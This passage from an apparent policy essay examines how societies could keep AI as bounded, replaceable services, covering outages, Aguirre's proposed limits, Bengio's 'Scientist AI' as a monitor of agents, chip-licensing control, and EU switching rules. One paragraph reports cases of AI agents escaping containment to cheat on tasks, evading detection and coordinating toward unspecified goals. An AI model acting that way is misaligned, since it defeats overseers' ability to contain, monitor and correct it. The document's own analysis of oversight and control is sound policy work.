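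The evidence on suppliers favours Drexler's view more than the evidence on skills does. Customers have changed models within a day when they had to, and several companies now offer similar ones. Such quick changes are possible mainly for text and code, where one model can replace another with little preparation. A hospital that has connected a supplier's service to its patient records and obtained regulators' approval for it would probably take much longer to switch.

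### When a whole country or network loses AI

The closest case to a whole country losing access to AI services is Italy, where the data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in spring 2023. Researchers compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe and, Hua reports, found no change in the overall output of experienced ones. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, and programmers still did most of their work by hand. Because Italy was not yet dependent on AI services, the result is a useful baseline for a similar study now.

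Nobody has deliberately repeated the experiment, but failures of shared infrastructure approximate it for a few hours. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT, its rival Claude and the social network X became unreachable for many users at the same time because all three relied on Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web. According to Cloudflare, a file that one of its machine-learning systems used to recognise automated visitors unexpectedly doubled in size, and the software that read it crashed.

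Cloudflare's engineers restored most traffic after about three hours by putting back an earlier, working version of the file. The quick recovery supports Drexler's case for fixed versions that people can restore. During the outage, a user who had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude as a precaution could still have lost access to both. Three hours is too short to show whether people could have done without the services for a month.

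Governments took the Fable 5 suspension as a warning about much longer interruptions. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders worried that American rules could cut off their countries' projects. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that India's debate about building its own AI included proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year. That sum gives some idea of what politicians think a national alternative would cost, which a large country could afford but many small ones could not.

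A sector can also lose the places where people get help from one another. If everyone asked a chatbot instead, these communities might shrink until they were no longer useful in an emergency. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no change on Reddit, a large discussion site, when ChatGPT arrived. Reddit's communities for curious questions lost about 18% of their posts a year compared with other communities of similar size, but they had been shrinking at the same rate for at least five years before ChatGPT existed. The method could have missed a change of less than about 9%.

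Aviation has relied on automation for much longer than any sector has relied on language models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises research finding that pilots who use automation largely keep their manual flying skills but get worse at noticing what is happening, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. If the same holds for AI services, people who depend on them could still perform routine steps well and struggle mainly when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they would most need to work without those services.

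There is no direct evidence of how hard it would be for a whole sector to do without AI, because no large sector has yet handed most of its work to AI and then tried to take it back. No study has observed long-run lock-in either. None of these studies could have, because such lock-in would last for centuries, and the longest of the studies that removed AI, the Norwegian trial, ran for three and a half years.

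## Policies that favour bounded services and keep an exit open

A government might want AI to stay within bounded services and also want people to be able to stop relying on those services, but a policy that serves one aim can harm the other. If a company lets anyone download its model, a hospital that uses it can leave its supplier, but somebody else can remove the safeguards and build an agent. If the law allows only three licensed companies to run powerful models, the government can prevent agents more easily, but customers have fewer suppliers to choose from.

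### Writing down good practice

The interim guidelines Drexler proposed in 2019 would have required almost nothing new of developers. They were meant to explain why the AI research of the time was safe, preserve the habits that made it safe, and get developers and safety researchers used to writing rules together. His services model already relies on most of these habits, such as setting bounded tasks, testing before release and keeping development separate from the product. He also wanted developers to keep trying many related designs and tasks, which teaches them what a kind of system can do and how it tends to surprise them.

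Once developers had adopted these easy rules, the same group could write harder ones when needed. Drexler thought the guidelines could start modestly because current research posed no high-level risk. He also expected small failures to come before large ones, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones.

Recent incidents make it harder to call current research safe. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in September 2026, describes cases in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. These incidents fit Drexler's expectation of early warnings. But guidelines that only recorded current practice would now include the practice that led to them.

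### Limits on a combination of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is strong only in autonomy. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4 only in generality. Aguirre proposes legally binding rules that become stricter as a system combines more of these properties. Several of the rules require a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

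| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on the use, possibly an approved safety case |
| Two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| Any number, but the model exceeds a cap on computing | Banned until countries agree to raise the cap | Banned until countries agree to raise the cap |

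The cap would start at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a model. Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would change liability law first. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if the developer had been careful. If the developer showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive, ordinary liability would apply instead, and victims would have to prove fault. The change would slow a race between companies only if they expected to have to pay.

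Aguirre cites Drexler's model as a way to build powerful AI from parts that each lack the dangerous combination. However, his definitions would make it hard for services as companies now build them to qualify for lighter rules. A system counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, and as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes. A general-purpose model that merely lacks permission to act would therefore count as autonomous, not passive. A system trained for a narrow job would qualify for lighter rules, but a general model given a narrow role probably would not.

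The cap would also discourage the use of diverse models, which Drexler relied on to prevent collusion, because it applies to all the computing behind an output, including the training of every model that contributed. If ten different models, each trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, worked on one drug proposal, the total would be 2 × 10²⁷, twice the cap. Ten copies of one such model would stay well below it, because their shared training counts once. But the count starts again wherever a person significantly changes the work, which would give a hospital a reason to keep its researchers involved.

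### An AI without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has broad knowledge but no goals, and explains the world without trying to change it. One part produces possible explanations of the data and estimates how likely each is. The other takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.

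The researchers argue that people could lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Their design has no goals, and its only action is to report probabilities. They would still allow narrow agents, such as one that runs a drug-discovery robot and can do nothing else.

A hospital could use a Scientist AI to check what its other systems propose. Suppose an agent wants to change a patient's dose, and two explanations fit the patient's test results. The likelier one has a probability of 80% and implies a 0.1% risk of serious harm. The other has a probability of 20% and implies a 30% risk. The Scientist AI would combine them:

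0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 30% ≈ 6.1%.

If the hospital blocks any action with a risk above 1%, it would block this one. A system that relied only on the likelier explanation would report a risk of 0.1% and allow the change.

Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. The system might therefore fail Aguirre's test for a passive system. They also say that the checking system must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, which is hard to meet while much richer companies keep improving their agents. As of 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small, specialised problems.

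Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has since produced a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor other models and block their actions. The safety case advances the argument for the design, but the system's value as a check depends on whether it can keep up with the leading agents.

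### Whether a ban has to hold everywhere

If one country bans unified agents, developers can move to another. Aguirre accepts this, and Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can end the race. A single exception could defeat a ban if the first unified agent gave its owner decisive power.

Aguirre proposes controlling the hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips. He wants the United States and China each to decide against building superintelligence, and then to enforce an agreement through these suppliers. Chips could stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their licence. Timing a chip's response to a message could also show roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. If the response arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip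 must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

This control may weaken over time. Huawei chips already handle part of DeepSeek's traffic. Aguirre also cites a finding that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same were true of the leading models, a training run at the cap in three years would match one that needs about 16 times as much computing today (2.5³ ≈ 16), so the authorities would have to keep lowering the cap.

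Control through chips could also make reliance on AI harder to reverse. With such control, an authority can switch off a foreign hospital's services by refusing to renew a licence. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 worried European and Canadian leaders for this reason, although it involved no special hardware.

Bengio and colleagues respond to the problem of exceptions by arguing that countries would agree to limits more readily if a safer kind of AI offered most of the benefits. They add that if negotiations failed, the same AI could help check other people's agents. Drexler replies that a ban does not have to be complete if defenders already have services as capable as a banned agent.

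A government can also limit what its own offices buy, without waiting for a treaty. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose that public bodies allow an AI system more autonomy only where they can hold someone accountable for its decisions. Under this rule, a court could let AI draft internal memos fairly freely, but if it began to use AI to recommend bail, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a person approve each recommendation, and provide a right of appeal. Such a rule would limit how much authority the state gave to AI, though it would not stop an agent built abroad.

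### European rules for leaving a supplier

The Data Act is one of two European Union laws that already deal with dependence on digital suppliers. Since 12 September 2025, its rules on switching have applied to companies that sell cloud computing and online software to customers in the EU. A customer may have to give notice of up to two months. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible, and the customer can ask for more time. After the move, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Providers may charge only what the move costs them until 12 January 2027, when switching must become free, though a fixed-term contract can still include a penalty for leaving early.

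These rules probably cover many online AI services. The customer can take its own data and the results the service produced for it, but has no right to the supplier's model or trade secrets. A hospital that had corrected a service's mistakes for five years could keep a record of the corrections but lose what the model had learned from them. Sellers of finished software must offer open interfaces and export data in a common format, but they do not have to make a rival's product work equally well.

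In 2024, after the Act became law, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing cloud customers to move their data out. When the switching rules began to apply, Google also made transfers free for European customers who use several clouds at once, and Microsoft offered such transfers at cost. But Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider each year, and it blamed technical barriers as well as fees. Cheaper transfers may therefore help customers who are ready to leave without leading many others to switch.

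The other law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), goes further but covers only finance. Since 17 January 2025 it has required banks, insurers and similar firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. For any service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must have a documented and tested plan for moving to another supplier or bringing the work back in-house. The contract must require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. These rules cover digital services in general, so a bank that used AI to decide on loans would probably need an exit plan.

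Many firms found even the register difficult. In a 2024 trial, about 1,000 firms submitted registers. Only 6.5% passed all 116 data checks, although about half of the others failed fewer than five. A firm that does not know exactly which suppliers it uses is unlikely to have a good plan for leaving them.

DORA also lets European authorities supervise suppliers that are critical to the whole financial sector. The authorities can inspect a supplier, recommend changes and fine it for withholding information. They cannot force it to follow a recommendation, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. The European authorities published the first list of 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare.

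### Keeping people and tools in reserve

The right to leave an AI service is of little use to an organisation that has no alternative. Maintaining fallback capacity costs money every year and may help only in an emergency.

Regular practice without AI takes time and can also worsen results. If AI raises adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, as one analysis of trials found, doctors who worked without it in a tenth of colonoscopies would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per thousand. Practice on simulators avoids this. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and may use a simulator to catch up. In a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator, and those with more practice flew more accurately. The pilots were not randomly assigned to practise, so the study is only moderate evidence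 that practice preserved their skill.

Minimum staffing rules keep enough people available to take over, but employers must pay salaries that automation would otherwise save. Large airliners must carry two pilots, so one can land if the other falls ill. In 2016, the Australian state of Queensland set minimum numbers of nurses in 27 hospitals. Researchers who compared these hospitals with others found fewer deaths, and shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice the cost of the extra nurses. The study is good evidence that a legal minimum can pay for itself in everyday care, but it did not test what happens when a machine fails.

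In May 2021 criminals encrypted many of the Irish health service's computers, and hospitals went back to paper. They kept emergency care going but cancelled many appointments, and restoring all the systems took about four months. Staff could manage because they still knew how to treat patients without the computers. Falling back on paper would have been much harder if an AI service had been making the diagnoses.

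Using a second supplier usually means losing discounts and paying to connect another system, but relying on one is risky. In 2024, a hurricane closed a factory that made about 60% of the United States' intravenous fluids, and many hospitals had to ration them. An AI customer would also have to check that its two suppliers did not depend on the same model or cloud.

Expiry dates can make officials reconsider a decision to delegate authority, but each review takes time, and a missed deadline can interrupt the service. An expiry date is also a weak protection if the organisation cannot manage without the service, because the date may be postponed. The EU, for example, required manufacturers of medical devices to replace old safety certificates with stricter ones by 2024. Too few had done so, and hospitals faced shortages, so the EU postponed the deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

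### A tax office after ten years

Suppose a tax office buys an AI service to assess a million complicated returns a year. Its staff used to spend half an hour on each return, so the work took about 313 people, each working 1,600 hours a year.

The office needs about 16 staff to keep assessing a random 5% of returns without seeing the service's answers. These 16 could also rebuild the workforce. If each experienced person can train four others in six months, there would be 80 people after six months and 400 after a year, which is more than enough. An office that had kept only three people would need a year and a half, and one that had kept nobody would have to find teachers elsewhere. A small reserve therefore makes rebuilding much faster, as long as its members still do the work themselves.

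The office could put the following clauses and duties in place when it buys the service.

| Clause or duty | What the office would have after ten years |
|---|---|
| The supplier hands over all decisions, reasons and corrections every three months, in an open format | Material for training staff or a new service |
| The office keeps a private set of cases that its own staff have decided | A test for any replacement, and for changes in the current service |
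| Staff assess 5% of returns without AI | 16 people in practice |
| A rival service, using a different model, assesses 10% of returns | A replacement already connected to the office's systems |
| The supplier continues on the old terms for two years after either side gives notice | Time to move |
| The service's authority to issue assessments without human approval expires every three years | A regular decision on whether to continue |
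| The office switches the service off in one region for a week each year | Evidence that the other measures work |

The records and the rival service follow recommendations by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. They want public bodies to record the inputs, model version, sources and uncertainty behind each AI decision, and to be able to change suppliers without redesigning their work.

If the supplier tripled its price in the tenth year, the office could hold it to the old terms for two years while the rival took over. But if a foreign government ordered the supplier to stop at once, that clause would be useless, because the supplier could not legally continue. The office would depend on the rival, which should be under a different government's control. If both services failed, the 16 staff could assess the largest returns and begin training others, while the office postponed the rest.

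Existing law would provide only some of this. DORA does not apply to a tax office. The Data Act would help the office recover its data, but a service built mostly for one customer is exempt from several of the Act's duties, including the ban on switching charges. The office should therefore negotiate these terms before it signs, while it can still easily choose another supplier. It also has to keep to the arrangement itself, and a manager who needs to cut costs in the sixth year may see the 16 staff as the easiest saving. It would be safer to put the 5% rule in a statute and have an outside auditor check it.

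### What each measure takes for granted

These measures rest on different views of where the danger lies. For each measure, the table gives the view it fits best and a doubt that follows from another view.

| Measure | View it fits best | Doubt from another view |
|---|---|---|
| Interim guidelines | Drexler: developers already have good reasons to build services | Ngo: they will stop when an agent works better |
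| Limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence | Ngo: unified agents would win if nothing stopped them | Narayanan and Kapoor: strict control could concentrate power |
| Scientist AI as a check on agents | Ngo: people will build powerful agents | Kulveit and colleagues: people could lose influence even if every system behaved |
| Switching rules and exit plans | Narayanan and Kapoor: people can correct their reliance on AI | Kulveit and colleagues: a new supplier leaves the dependence in place |
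| Practice, staffing minimums and expiry dates | Kulveit and colleagues: dependence grows through small, reasonable steps | Narayanan and Kapoor: people will keep much of the work anyway |

Aguirre's limits also depend on Drexler being largely right that services can provide most of the benefits of unified agents. Otherwise, countries would find it much harder to give those agents up.

All four views are compatible with keeping decision records, letting customers take their data with them, testing exit plans and retaining a small group of people who still do the work. For Drexler, these are ordinary ways to keep services replaceable. Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend preparing for failures. Someone who agreed with Ngo could accept the measures as protection against everyday breakdowns, while expecting them to do little against a powerful agent. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also supports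 the measures but implies that they are not enough. Sixteen trained assessors would help a tax office change its supplier, but they would not restore the influence taxpayers had when the state needed their work.
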